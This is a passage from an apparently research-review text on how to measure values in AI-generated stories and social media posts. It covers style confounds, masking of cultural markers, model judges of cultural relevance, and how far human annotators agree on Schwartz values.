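| Children should obey without asking why | +0.8 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
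| Children should not obey without asking why | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.7 |

Reversing the stance changes the score by 1.4, 1.0 and 1.2 points, an average of 1.2, so this scorer does detect stance. But the two official texts average +0.4 and the two casual ones −0.1. If two forums were each evenly split over obedience, and one wrote officially and the other casually, their average scores would differ by 0.5 points. Official language adds just 0.1 to the plain score in the top row but 0.5 in the bottom row, because the official tone hides much of the opposition, so the top row alone would understate the effect of style.

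The test should also include texts that take no side, such as a description of a school's rules, in the same three styles. If the official version scores higher for conformity than the casual one, register is affecting the score even though the text expresses hardly any values. Researchers should score each text several times to measure the noise, and score a paraphrase in its original style to see how much rewording alone changes the result. Deleting names and local words is a simpler test, but it does not change the register.

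The model that writes the variants should not also score them, because a model may favour its own wording. van Nuenen and Sachdeva left their rewriting model out of the judging for this reason. The check on the rewrites should also be independent of the measure used to select them. Islam (2026), in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, rewrote pairs of climate messages aimed at different audiences to make them more alike in tone. Narrowing the gap on a word-based index of persuasion increased the differences that two independent models measured between the messages. If researchers kept only the rewrites that scored as equivalent on a word list, they could end up with pairs that readers find different.

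People therefore need to check both kinds of pair without seeing the scores. For each pair in different styles, they should check that the two texts support the same value equally strongly. A rewriter might turn "children should obey" into "children are required to obey", which sounds more official but is also a stronger demand. For each pair with opposite stances, they should check that the stances are opposed and the style is the same. When the styles include a dialect or local forms of address, the checkers have to know them from use, or they may accept "sir" as a neutral replacement for "uncle".

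## Removing local names and words from AI-generated stories

Names and local words are easier to remove from a text than style is. A researcher can mask them by deleting each one or replacing it with a neutral token, without rewriting any sentences. Suppose a language model writes stories for Indian and American children, and a value scorer gives the Indian ones higher scores for tradition. If the gap disappears when the researcher masks the names, dishes and festivals, it depended on those words. If the gap remains, it comes from something else in the stories, possibly what the characters care about.

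Nobody seems to have published an experiment that removes local names and words from AI-generated stories and then measures the values in what remains. Two studies from 2026 come close. They removed cultural markers from language models' writing and tested whether the nationality or language behind it could still be identified from the rest.

### Templated and holistic localization

Localization means adapting a text to a particular country or culture. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. Templated localization puts local names, places and foods into a story that could happen anywhere. Holistic localization also changes the plot, setting, themes or values.

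They illustrate the difference with stories about honesty. In the templated pair, a boy buys a snack after sports practice, notices that he has too much change and goes back to return it. The American version has Mark, baseball, Chicago and a sandwich, and the Indian version has Biren, cricket, Bangalore and a samosa. In the holistic pair, Mark returns an extra five-dollar bill to a bagel shop in Pittsburgh, while Biren, a driver in Mumbai, turns back at the end of a tiring shift because a passenger has left a bag behind.

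Even the holistic stories both praise honesty, so a new plot does not necessarily bring new values. Two stories can also share a plot until the last scene and then differ in values, with the daughter obeying her parents in one but not the other. Holistic localization is defined by plots, themes and values together, so a test for it can't show which of them varies.

### Finding the words that mark a nationality

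Bhatt and colleagues asked five models to write children's stories in English, each on a given topic and for a child of a given nationality. Each model wrote 120,625 stories, five for every combination of 125 topics and 193 nationalities. Most of the topics came from frameworks for comparing cultures, such as the World Values Survey and moral foundations theory. "Corruption" and "recognition", for example, started as survey questions.

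To find the markers, the team measured how strongly each word is associated with each nationality, using normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). The standard formula is

NPMI = log [p(w, c) ÷ (p(w) × p(c))] ÷ −log p(w, c).

Here p(w) is the share of all words in the collection that are w, p(c) is the share that belong to stories for nationality c, and p(w, c) is the share that are w and belong to those stories. The first logarithm compares how often w appears in stories for c with how often it would by chance. Dividing by the second keeps the result between −1 and 1 and stops very rare words from dominating the list.

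Suppose Indian stories make up 0.5 per cent of the text, "samosa" is one word in 10,000, and 80 per cent of its uses are in Indian stories. Then p(w, c) is 0.00008, which is 160 times what chance would give, and

NPMI = log 160 ÷ −log 0.00008 = 5.08 ÷ 9.43 = 0.54.

A word like "table", spread evenly over the nationalities, scores 0.

To decide how many of the top-scoring words to mask, the team trained a classifier to identify a story's nationality and masked more words until the classifier failed. On GPT-4o mini's original stories, the classifier's F1 was 0.968, compared with 0.005 for guessing. It fell to the level of guessing when they masked the 11 per cent of the vocabulary most associated with each nationality. The figure was also 11 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 9 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, and 17 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

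As a control, the team masked the same number of random words. Accuracy also fell, but it stayed higher at every percentage than when they masked words with high NPMI. Damaging the text therefore explains only part of the loss. Most of what the classifier used to recognise nationality was in the high-NPMI words.

These words may make up a larger part of the stories than Bhatt and colleagues suggest by calling them a small subset of the vocabulary. The percentages are shares of the distinct words in the stories for all 193 nationalities combined. Thousands of those words are names and places that never appear in a Norwegian story, for example, so eleven per cent of the combined vocabulary could be a large part of the words that the Norwegian stories use.

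The fall to chance is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the team trained the classifier on complete stories and then tested it on masked ones. A classifier that relies on names like "Arjun" and "Bangalore" can sort complete stories without learning anything about their plots. It will then fail when the names are removed, whether or not the plots differ. Training a new classifier on masked stories would be a fairer test. Researchers who try to erase a feature from a text's vectors have to check for the same reason whether a newly trained classifier can recover it.

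### What the masked stories share

The second stage of the study doesn't depend on the classifier. If models fill in templates, masking the markers should make stories for different nationalities more alike. To measure this, Bhatt and colleagues split each story into all its overlapping four-word sequences and divided the number of sequences two stories share by the number that appear in either. Take two invented sentences:

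- A boy named Arjun loved to play cricket.
- A boy named Timmy loved to play baseball.

Each has five four-word sequences, all of which include a name or a sport, so the overlap is 0 out of 10. After masking, the five sequences are identical and the overlap is 5 out of 5.

The table gives the average overlap between GPT-4o mini's stories on the same topic.

| | Different nationalities | Same nationality |
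|---|---|---|
| Original stories | 0.0161 | 0.0217 |
| Markers masked | 0.0206 | 0.0247 |
| Random words masked | 0.0080 | 0.0224 |

Masking local names and words raised the overlap between stories for different nationalities by 28 per cent for one model. For the other four models, the overlap rose by 26 to 67 per cent, and a measure based on the longest shared sequence rose by 12 to 23 per cent. One recurring template, "there lived a young boy named X", appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities. X was Timmy for America, Liwei for China, Julien for France and Arjun for India.

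Stories for the same nationality are repeated answers to an identical prompt, so their overlap is a useful baseline. After masking, GPT-4o mini's stories for different nationalities overlapped 83 per cent as much as its stories for the same nationality, up from 74 per cent before. Changing the nationality therefore changed the shared phrasing only a little more than repeating the prompt did. The remaining difference suggests that some traces of nationality survive the masking, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge, even though their classifier could no longer detect any.

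Random masking is a less convincing control here than it was for the classifier. It halved the overlap between nationalities but hardly changed the overlap within them, which suggests that each nationality had its own list of random words. If the list for India includes "loved" and the list for America doesn't, masking breaks up phrases containing that word that their stories shared. Masking markers breaks up far fewer shared phrases, because markers seldom appear in other nationalities' stories. The comparison with the original stories is better evidence for templates.

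All these overlaps are tiny. Two masked stories share about 2 per cent of their four-word sequences (0.0206), and even repeated answers to one prompt share only 2.5 per cent. Two stories with the same plot in different words would also score close to zero, so the measure can detect reused phrases but is a poor guide to how similar the plots are, and a worse one to values. For example, "She did what her father asked" and "She never did what her father asked" share most of their words, but one describes obedience and the other disobedience.

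The shared phrases may also be ordinary for the genre. Human authors of children's stories reuse openings too, and the study has no human stories for comparison. "X became a role model", which appeared for 192 nationalities, looks more like a shared idea of how a good story ends. But a prompt for a children's story about honesty practically calls for a hero who is honest and admired for it. Because the prompt sets the value, stories for every nationality could agree on it even if the model would not otherwise give them all the same values. Bhatt and colleagues accept that the genre may have made the stories more alike.

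*AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) used a more open prompt, which asked only for a 1,500-word "potential" Norwegian, Angolan or other national story. It covered 236 countries and combined counting with close reading to test whether GPT-4o mini uses a standard plot whatever the nationality. The preference for stability reported in the title seems to fit the conservation side of Schwartz's circle. This is closer to a finding about values than a count of shared phrases would be, but it comes from readings of plots and not from a value score.

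All these models are old by now. GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2022 or 2023, and Gemma 3, the newest in Bhatt and colleagues' study, came out in early 2025. Current models may vary their plots more, and researchers could quickly check this with the same method.

### Value words among the markers

NPMI selects words for their association with a nationality, not for being names. The masked words can therefore include words that express values. Bhatt and colleagues compared their markers with a list of national stereotypes, and the matches show what else the masking removed:

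| Stories for | Model | Some of the masked words |
|---|---|---|
| India | GPT-4o mini | religious, mystic, vegetarian |
| Japan | Llama 3.3 70B | courteous, samurai |
| Kenya | Llama 3.1 8B | industrious |
| Germany | Llama 3.1 8B | punctual, thorough |
| Turkey | GPT-3.5 Turbo | conservative, ruthless |

"Religious" relates to tradition, "courteous" to conformity and "industrious" to achievement. If GPT-4o mini calls Indian characters religious more often than other characters, that is a difference in value content, though perhaps a stereotyped one. Masking the word removes that difference. A researcher who scored the masked stories for tradition would then find a smaller gap between the Indian stories and the rest, and could wrongly conclude that all of the original gap came from local words such as "samosa" and "cricket".

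Such words are a small minority of the markers. Australia had the highest share of markers that matched a known stereotype, at about 2 per cent. But the list covered only stereotypes, so a word like "prayed" or "elders" could be a marker without being on the list. Masking only proper names would avoid most of this problem, but it would leave in local words like "samosas".

### Markers in English, French and Chinese

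In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed two kinds of clue, language and names, separately. They used 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese, all about people in 18 occupations. Some outputs are sentence completions, and the rest are stories and news items. A language model picked out the cultural markers in the stories and news items, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each marker's relevance to the English-, French- and Chinese-speaking contexts on a scale from 1 to 7.

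Based on the ratings, the models seemed to adapt to the culture of each language. Markers in French stories scored 4.26 points higher for the French context than for the other two on average. The corresponding gap was 2.42 points in English stories and 2.94 in Chinese stories. The gaps were slightly larger for news in all three languages.

Feng and colleagues then tested how easily a simple classifier could tell which language a marker came from. The table shows its balanced accuracy, which is the share of markers it classified correctly in each language, averaged across languages. The examples are markers of the kinds Feng and colleagues list, and the masked versions illustrate the procedure.

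| Version of the marker | Chinese example | French example | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 李奶奶 | Moulin à vent | 0.991 |
| Translated into English | Grandma Li | Windmill | 0.721 |
| Translated, names masked | Grandma X | Windmill | 0.558 |
| Guessing | | | 0.333 |

The first figure is unsurprising and less informative than the other two, because the classifier only had to tell Chinese characters from French and English spelling. Translation and masking together removed about two-thirds of the classifier's advantage over guessing. An audit that treated recognisable differences between the original markers as evidence of cultural understanding would mostly have measured language and names.

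About a third of the advantage remained. Some of it could come from words like "croissant" and "abacus", which are not names and so were not masked, and some from words for values. Either kind would help the classifier. Feng and colleagues count "value orientations" as one of their ten categories of marker, with examples such as "individualism", "liberté" and a Chinese phrase for collective dedication. The figure of 0.558 doesn't separate the effect of food words from that of value words.

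The result also doesn't estimate how much culture remains in the stories. The team translated and masked the markers on their own, without the surrounding text, and most were only a few words long. "New York" becomes a single neutral token, which leaves nothing to classify, whereas a story set in New York would still have its plot. The markers also came from only 3,926 texts, or 6.6 per cent of the stories and news items. The other texts had no marker that met the criteria for inclusion, so the test didn't cover any cultural differences they contain.

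In another of the team's experiments, the same masking worked well in English and Chinese but hardly at all in French. The team trained classifiers to identify whether a story's main character was female or male, then deleted names and words such as "she" and repeated the test. AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing, fell from 0.999 to 0.634 in English stories and from 0.994 to 0.674 in Chinese ones. In French stories it fell only from 0.998 to 0.994, because French also marks gender in the endings of adjectives and participles. Cultural cues may also survive in grammar, since a polite verb form can indicate respect for an elder even after the elder's name and title are removed.

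### Asking people to check the markers

Masking depends on choosing the right words, so Feng and colleagues had 39 native speakers check 178 of the markers. Each person read eight stories or news items, judged whether two proposed markers in each were cultural markers, and rated how relevant they were to the context that person knew. These judgments gave 624 comparisons with the automated labels.

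The raters agreed with the model's choice of marker in 80.0 per cent of cases. But they saw only the words the model had selected, so the check can reveal false markers but not missed ones. Missed markers are the greater danger for masking, because if the model overlooks even one Chinese festival in a story, a scorer can still respond to it.

Agreement on relevance was much weaker. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.280 between Claude's ratings and people's, and the average difference was 2.09 points on the seven-point scale. Two people did not agree very well with each other either, with a kappa of 0.376 and an average difference of 1.79 points. The rank correlation between Claude and people was higher, at 0.555, so part of the disagreement is about how high to score rather than which markers matter more.

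The raters judged relevance only to their own context. No French speaker rated how relevant a croissant is to English or Chinese speakers, so the 4.26-point French advantage depends on Claude's ratings for those two contexts. The direction may well be right, since croissants aren't traditional in China, but the human ratings don't confirm the size of the advantage.

### Scoring values without the local detail

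Another way to remove local detail is to reduce a story to its moral. "Hard work pays off" expresses a value without mentioning any names or dishes. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) collected such morals and scored them for Schwartz values. Their scores are the closest thing to a measure of values with the local markers removed.

The researchers translated plot summaries of 14 novels from different countries into 14 languages. Three different people wrote a moral for each summary in each language, 588 people in all. Models wrote morals for the same summaries in the role of native speakers from the same countries. All but two small models wrote morals that were more alike across languages than people's were. Those two models' morals also matched people's poorly, so their variety probably reflected low quality.

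GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled which of the ten Schwartz values each moral expressed. The models' morals expressed common values such as security and benevolence more often than people's did, and rarer ones such as power and hedonism less often. This fits the idea that models give every culture the same few lessons.

The labels are a weak point, however. GPT-4o found none of the ten values in 35.9 per cent of people's morals but in only 2.6 per cent of the models' morals. Gemini's figures were 4.8 and 0.1 per cent. People may express fewer of Schwartz's values or express them less explicitly. "Fate takes strange paths", one of the human morals, is hard to place on the circle. A labelling model may also recognise values more easily in another model's prose. That would be an effect of style, like those that content-preserving rewrites reveal. Wu and Piper warn against treating the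 labels as ground truth.

The morals people wrote for stories also varied surprisingly little by culture. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, the average similarity between two morals for the same story was 0.42 when their writers spoke different languages and about 0.43 when they spoke the same one. That difference could be chance. With only three morals per story in each language, the study could easily have missed real differences. But if the differences between cultures are this small, a model that writes similar stories for different nationalities hasn't necessarily got the values wrong.

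The models in this study interpreted novels and did not write stories. To measure how much cultural markers affect the value scores of AI-generated stories, researchers would still have to score the stories, change the markers and rescore them. Swapping the markers may work better than masking them, because a text full of neutral tokens is unlike anything a scorer normally reads. By scoring every story once with Indian markers and once with American ones, researchers could separate the effect of the markers from that of the stories, as in the invented table of plots and wording. Before the swap, people who know both cultures should remove words like "religious" from the list, because they belong to the story's values, and decide how to handle "uncle".

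Such a test needs prompts that leave the story's outcome open. *TALES* (2025), which recruited 108 people from 71 places in India to find cultural misrepresentations in AI-generated stories, has a good one. The model must write about a young person in a given place who is torn between a traditional value and a personal desire. Changing the names can neither create nor hide a difference between Pune and Leeds in how often the young person chooses tradition.

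### Model judges of cultural relevance

Researchers often ask a language model to rate how well a story fits a culture instead of scoring the story's values. Cultural fit is different from values, because a story can get the food, clothes and forms of address right while its characters have the same goals as characters in stories from anywhere else. A model that counts such details would also give high ratings to stories made by inserting local details into a template. Comparing the model's ratings with those of people from the culture shows whether it at least measures cultural fit.

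In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), Ochieng, Ali and colleagues made this comparison for five African communities. Seven models wrote 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes, in Portuguese for the Xichangana community in Mozambique and in English for the others. Nineteen community members and five model judges, including GPT-5.5, rated the stories on the same 0 to 100 scale. Human agreement in the table is the intraclass correlation for a single rater, where 1 is perfect agreement.

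| Community | Raters | Human agreement | Average human score | Correlation of judges with people | Judges' average minus people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 3 | 0.81 | 57.4 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Luo | 6 | 0.63 | 65.6 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Kikuyu | 4 | 0.60 | 76.2 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| AmaXhosa | 2 | 0.63 | 62.8 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |
| Xichangana | 4 | 0.33 | 24.5 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |

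The judges did well for Luo and Hausa stories and poorly for the others. For comparisons between communities, the last column matters most. People rated the Kikuyu stories about 52 points higher than the Xichangana ones. GPT-5.5 was 15 points too low on the former and 36 too high on the latter, which puts both at about 61. Anyone relying on it would have concluded that the models write equally well for the two communities. (The human gap is not exact either, since each community had its own raters, who may have had different standards.)

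In group discussions, the raters explained why familiar markers were not enough. One story had a single Kikuyu name that felt "thrown in" among details from other cultures. Another described *umxhentso*, an AmaXhosa dance, as a food. Xichangana raters objected to a character who wore a hat in hospital, which they consider disrespectful, and to Portuguese that sounded Brazilian. They still judged 72 per cent of the passages they highlighted to be connected to their culture. A story can thus get a low score even when most of its markers are suitable, and counting markers would not predict that low score.

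The judges' instructions probably encouraged them to look for markers. The scale starts at "no cultural markers", the prompt lists categories of marker, and the judge has to quote examples. Human raters used nearly the same scale, but they also knew how people in Maputo speak. As with other prompted scorers, the judges' consistency was not evidence of accuracy. Repeated runs of a judge picked largely the same passages (average F1 0.78), but the overlap with the passages human raters picked was only 0.22, even counting partial matches.

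A story's language also affects how well judges do. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and two people per country rate how accurately stories reflect a country's traditions, customs, values and norms. The table gives separate correlations for English and local-language stories.

| Country | GPT-4o and people, English | Two people, English | GPT-4o and people, local language | Two people, local language |
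|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| China | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Egypt | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For Indonesian stories in English, people agreed with each other no better than with GPT-4o. For Chinese and Egyptian stories, they agreed closely with each other but GPT-4o's ratings did not match theirs, so the judge missed something that both people saw. GPT-4o may have matched people better in local languages largely because some of those stories were badly written. The Arabic stories by Llama 3.1 8B scored only about 2 out of 10 for fluency, and GPT-4o's correlation with people in Arabic was 0.9 for fluency, coherence and cultural relevance alike. When some stories are barely readable, a judge can match people on every criterion just by recognizing those stories.

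Studies of other kinds of text give equally mixed results. In *DIWALI* (2025), two small model judges gave texts adapted for Indian readers higher scores for cultural relevance than five people did. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared scores from Gemini 2.0 Flash and a human annotator on 1,238 answers. Weighted kappa was 0.83 on one criterion but about 0.1 on two others, where Gemini's average scores were around ten times the annotator's.

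The best result comes from *CURE* (2025), in which a judge's ratings of 400 answers about cultural situations correlated with people's ratings at 0.72 to 0.81. But these were answers to set questions, which are probably easier to rate than stories, and in about a quarter of the worst disagreements the judge had mistaken length for coherence. A judge that agrees with people in one setting also may not agree with them in another. A researcher who tested Ochieng and colleagues' judges only on Luo stories would have had good reason to trust them, and would then have overrated the Xichangana stories by about 40 points.

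## How far readers agree on the values in a post

A scorer's agreement with people means little if the people don't agree with one another. Raters agreed only loosely on how relevant a cultural marker is, and readers also agree little on the values in ordinary social media posts. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had 1,079 Americans rate 5,211 posts from X (formerly Twitter) for the nineteen Schwartz values. Two people's ratings of the same post had an average rank correlation of only 0.20.

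### Choosing and labelling the posts

The posts came from the feeds of 281 American users of X, who installed a browser extension in May 2024. The extension copied posts from the accounts they followed and from the feed that X's algorithm chose for them. Of the 265,442 posts it copied, 142,652 were distinct, public and in English.

GPT-4o then screened the posts, removing 37 per cent as too hard to understand and a small number as sexual, violent or derogatory. It also rated each remaining post from 0 to 6 on every value. For each user and each value, Epstein and colleagues looked for a post rated at least 4. They had prompted GPT-4o to count opposition to a value as well as support for it, so a high rating could mean that a post supported the value or opposed it.

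The sample is therefore richer in values and easier to understand than a real feed, and the results don't show how people read the vague posts that GPT-4o removed. The filter was also imprecise. It matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 70 per cent of the 158 posts checked.

Each participant rated 30 posts, for 32,370 annotations in all, and a typical post had six readers. Before starting, participants practised on four posts that the team had written to express particular values, and had to get at least two of four test posts right.

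To save time, readers worked down a tree of values. They began with broad categories, such as outcomes for oneself or for others, and considered narrower values only within the categories they thought the post expressed. A reader who saw no openness to change in a post, for example, was not asked about stimulation. This can magnify small disagreements, because a single "no" near the top rules out several values at once.

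### Agreement between readers

One post points out that not every disability is visible. Everyone who rated it thought it strongly expressed universalism–concern, and nobody thought it expressed tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some saw a strong reminder to be humble about what we conclude from other people's appearance, while others saw much less humility in it. This may be partly because they understood the word differently. Schwartz's humility means recognising one's own insignificance in the larger scheme of things, which isn't the same as being slow to judge others.

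To measure agreement on a post, Epstein and colleagues correlated two readers' rankings of the nineteen values. When a post expresses few values, a small disagreement lowers this correlation a lot. If both readers see only concern, the correlation is 1. If one of them also sees humility, equally strongly, it falls to 0.69. If each reader sees only one value and the two values differ, it is −0.06. The team also had to leave out cases where both readers saw no values, even though that is perfect agreement. The correlations in the table are therefore more useful for comparison with one another than as absolute levels of agreement.

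| A reader's ratings compared with | Average rank correlation | Relative to another reader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 | −18% |
| Another reader | 0.201 | – |
| The average of the other readers | 0.260 | +29% |
| GPT-4o trained on readers' averages | 0.294 | +46% |
| Personalised scorer | 0.334 | +66% |

GPT-4o is an old model by now, and a current one might match readers better without extra training.

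Epstein and colleagues report distances on the 0 to 6 scale for single values. The next table gives some of them, along with readers' average ratings of the posts GPT-4o picked for a value and of all other posts.

| Value | Rating of posts picked for it | Rating of other posts | Distance between a reader and the others' average | Distance between trained GPT-4o and the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
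| Nature | 3.08 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Caring | 2.55 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.03 |
| Concern | 2.45 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 0.87 |
| Tradition | 1.68 | 0.68 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| Humility | 1.43 | 1.35 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
| Personal security | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Dominance | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| **Average of all nineteen** | | | **1.11** | **0.76** |

Readers seem to agree best on personal security and dominance, mostly because they seldom see either value, so nearly everyone answers 0 and the distances between ratings are small. They differ most on caring and humility. Humility is also the only value for which the screening clearly failed, since readers rated the posts GPT-4o had picked for it hardly any higher than the rest. The screening worked best for nature, perhaps because a post that values nature is usually also about nature.

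### A scorer fitted to each reader

Epstein and colleagues respond to the disagreement by predicting each reader's ratings separately. They first trained GPT-4o on the average ratings of 600 posts whose readers agreed unusually well, so that it could estimate a consensus rating for any post. Participants also rated 25 calibration items, each pairing a post with one value. In one item, they judged how far "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" expresses hedonism. For each value, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that pool their predictions) then combines the consensus ratings with the reader's 25 answers. If the consensus rating for humility in the disability post were 2, the forest might predict a 4 for a reader who tends to see humility in many posts and a 0 for one who rarely sees it.

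The personalised scorer's correlation of 0.334 is 66 per cent above the agreement between two readers, and 28 per cent above a reader's agreement with the average of the others. Most of the improvement came from the consensus model, which reached 0.294 without any information about the reader. Personalisation added only 0.04, and part of that may come from the forests' training on ratings of 3,000 posts rather than from the calibration answers. Testing a version without those answers would show how much. The test used new posts but not new people, so the scorer may do worse for someone whose other ratings were not in its training data.

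An apparent difference in perspective between annotators can also be a difference in how often they use each label. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, modelled the 23 annotators of the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus individually, which raised the average F1 for predicting their labels from 0.63 to 0.73. A much simpler model, which only adjusts how likely each annotator is to use each label, reached 0.67. It did about as well when Ren and colleagues replaced its learned adjustments with the rates at which each annotator had used each label.

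The larger model's gain is also hard to interpret. Different groups of annotators labelled different sets of tweets, and the values expressed in this corpus vary greatly by topic. Who labelled a tweet therefore indicates something about its topic, although the tweet's words do too.

### Why a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, show by simulation that a model can agree with annotators more closely than they agree with each other. Agreement between people is therefore not the upper limit on a model's score that researchers often take it to be. In the simplest case, two annotators follow the same rule but apply it unreliably, and their labels agree at a Cohen's kappa of 0.16. A model trained on those labels learns the rule without the random errors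 and agrees with each annotator at a kappa of about 0.35.

The same reasoning gives a rough ceiling for a consensus scorer. Suppose every reader's ratings combine a shared reading of the post with personal variation. If two readers correlate at 0.201, each correlates with the shared reading at √0.201, or about 0.45. A perfect consensus scorer would therefore correlate with each reader at about 0.45, more than twice the correlation between readers and well above 0.294. A model that agrees with people more than they agree with one another may just be closer to the average reading.

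Average ratings can be stable even when individual raters disagree. Demetriou, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Estimating Personal Values in Song Lyrics*, collected ratings of 360 songs from a median of 27 Americans per song. The average ratings had a reliability above 0.9 for each of the ten Schwartz values. With 27 raters, that requires an average correlation of only about 0.25 between pairs of raters. Yet for 62 songs, the raters did not rank any value consistently, and for another 96 they ranked only one value consistently.

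### Is disagreement information or error?

Epstein and colleagues are perspectivists, who hold that a text can have several valid labels and that differences between annotators' labels are informative. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of perspectivism, which keeps every annotator's labels in the data, from a strong form, which also uses the differences between them to train and evaluate models.

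The study's best evidence that carelessness alone doesn't explain the disagreement is that it has a pattern. For eight of the nineteen values, how strongly readers held the value themselves predicted whether they would see it in a post. Republicans were more likely than others to see six of the values, including hedonism and humility. However, a habit of giving high ratings to everything, including oneself, might explain some of the link between the values readers held and those they saw.

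Expert-coding projects treat much of the disagreement as error. The project that produced expert labels in nine languages trained its annotators on shared guidelines and had curators settle the annotators' disagreements. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* treats disagreement on moral labels as noise that makes classifiers less accurate.

Training may not reduce disagreement much. Weber, Mangus and colleagues (2018), in *Extracting Latent Moral Information from Text Narratives*, compared groups of students who coded news articles for moral foundations. Some had an hour of online training, while others trained for about two and a half hours a week in year-long seminars. The extra training did not substantially improve agreement. Weber and colleagues also suspect that many earlier studies achieved high agreement in ways that made the coding less valid. Coders who discuss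 examples every week can learn to give the same answers without getting better at recognising moral content.

The choice of texts and questions probably matters more. When Chetvergov and colleagues asked people to pick the main value in short Russian texts, two annotators made the same choice 62 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.58. The texts had passed a filter for clarity, and each annotator could pick only one value.

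Majority votes can hide real ambiguity. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, cite an argument that a multi-party system "would bring many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". One annotator linked it to universalism, and another to achievement and personal security. A model trained to predict whether four annotators would disagree about a value reached an F1 of 0.80, against 0.51 for guessing. Predicting each annotator's labels and then checking whether they differed gave an F1 of 0.36 at best. It was apparently easier to predict whether readers would disagree than how each would label an argument. But readers don't disagree about plainly irrelevant values, so the successful model may mainly have identified which values were relevant.

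Disagreement between annotators can be an error in some cases and a legitimate difference in reading in others. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) separates disagreement that a better design would resolve from disagreement that comes from who the annotators are. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) separates valid readings from misread instructions and lapses of attention.

In *Whose Values?*, two participants saw different values in a post about a solar storm. One saw care because the writer was warning other people. The other thought of the northern lights and saw humility and an appreciation of nature. The first was judging the act of posting and the second the event itself, so clearer instructions might have led them to agree. Demetriou and colleagues avoided a similar ambiguity by telling raters to judge the values of a song's speaker, who may not share the songwriter's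 views.

Another useful check would be to have people rate the same posts again some weeks later, because disagreements that reflect a real difference in perspective should recur, while those caused by careless answers probably wouldn't.

### Confounds when there is no single correct reading

If every text has one correct label, a confound is anything that moves the score away from that label. The invented sentence about Priya, who left her parents' flat in Pune to live alone, expresses self-direction. A scorer or reader that finds conformity in it because of the place name is wrong, and the remedy is retraining.

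If several readings can be valid, a score is confounded only relative to a particular reader or group. Some people may read "Kindly refrain from depositing refuse in the river" as a demand for obedience, and for them a high conformity score is accurate. A scorer that matches such readings might be good enough for a social media feed that ranks posts by the values each user sees in them, one of the applications Epstein and colleagues have in mind, but not for a comparison of India with Britain, because a scorer fitted to readers who stereotype India will reproduce the stereotype.

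Perspectivists don't have to accept every reaction as valid, however. A researcher could show readers the sentence about Priya beside the matching one about Emma in Leeds, and ask whether the two should get the same rating. If readers who rated them differently now say the ratings should be equal, they have found a confound by their own standards. Others might defend the difference, for example by arguing that moving out alone defies stronger expectations in Pune and so shows more self-direction. They may be right, in which case a scorer that ignored the place would miss a real difference in self-direction.

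### Readers who infer values from topic and tone

Readers may rely on the same shortcuts as scorers. In *Whose Values?*, two participants read a post in which an American football player thanks a former primary-school teacher. One saw caring and dependability, reasoning that people should thank those who inspire them. The other saw achievement and explained, "It is about his success." Each seems to have inferred the values from what they thought the post was about.

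Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, tested whether how a reader judges a text's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic (SEAT) helps to predict the values the same reader sees in it. Five computer science students labelled 50 comments on energy policy by residents of a Dutch municipality. They agreed fairly well on topic, with a kappa of 0.51, but only slightly on sentiment (0.17) and hardly at all on emotions (0.004) or values (0.01).

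The small model Llama-3.1-8B then predicted each student's value labels. Given only the comment, it had an average F1 of 0.22. When the prompt added all four kinds of label that the student had given to the comment and to nine similar ones, the average rose to 0.35. The F1 was highest, at 0.44, for the student who knew the most about value theory. Adding only one kind of label helped little, and Dobrinoiu and colleagues conclude that people combine several cues when they interpret values. But the model may have learned partly from the student's value labels, which the nine examples also included. The study did not compare these examples with ones that contained only value labels.

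Topic may be an exception to the finding that single cues don't help. When the prompt included a label for the comment itself but no other examples, topic gave the best predictions for all five students, averaging 0.26 against 0.22 for sentiment or emotion and 0.18 for argument. The advantage disappeared when the prompt included more examples, and with only 50 comments it could be chance. The students can't all have inferred values from topic in the same way, or they would have agreed on values nearly as well as on topic. One student may connect wind farms with protecting nature, and another with a secure energy supply.

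Cues that readers do share are more dangerous for validation. Suppose value content explains 8 per cent of the variation in each reader's ratings, topic explains 12 per cent, and personal differences explain the rest, all independently. Two readers would then correlate at 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.20, about the level that Epstein and colleagues found. The correlations between readers and two very different scorers would be

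perfect measure of value content, ignoring topic: √0.08 = 0.28

measure of topic alone: √0.12 = 0.35

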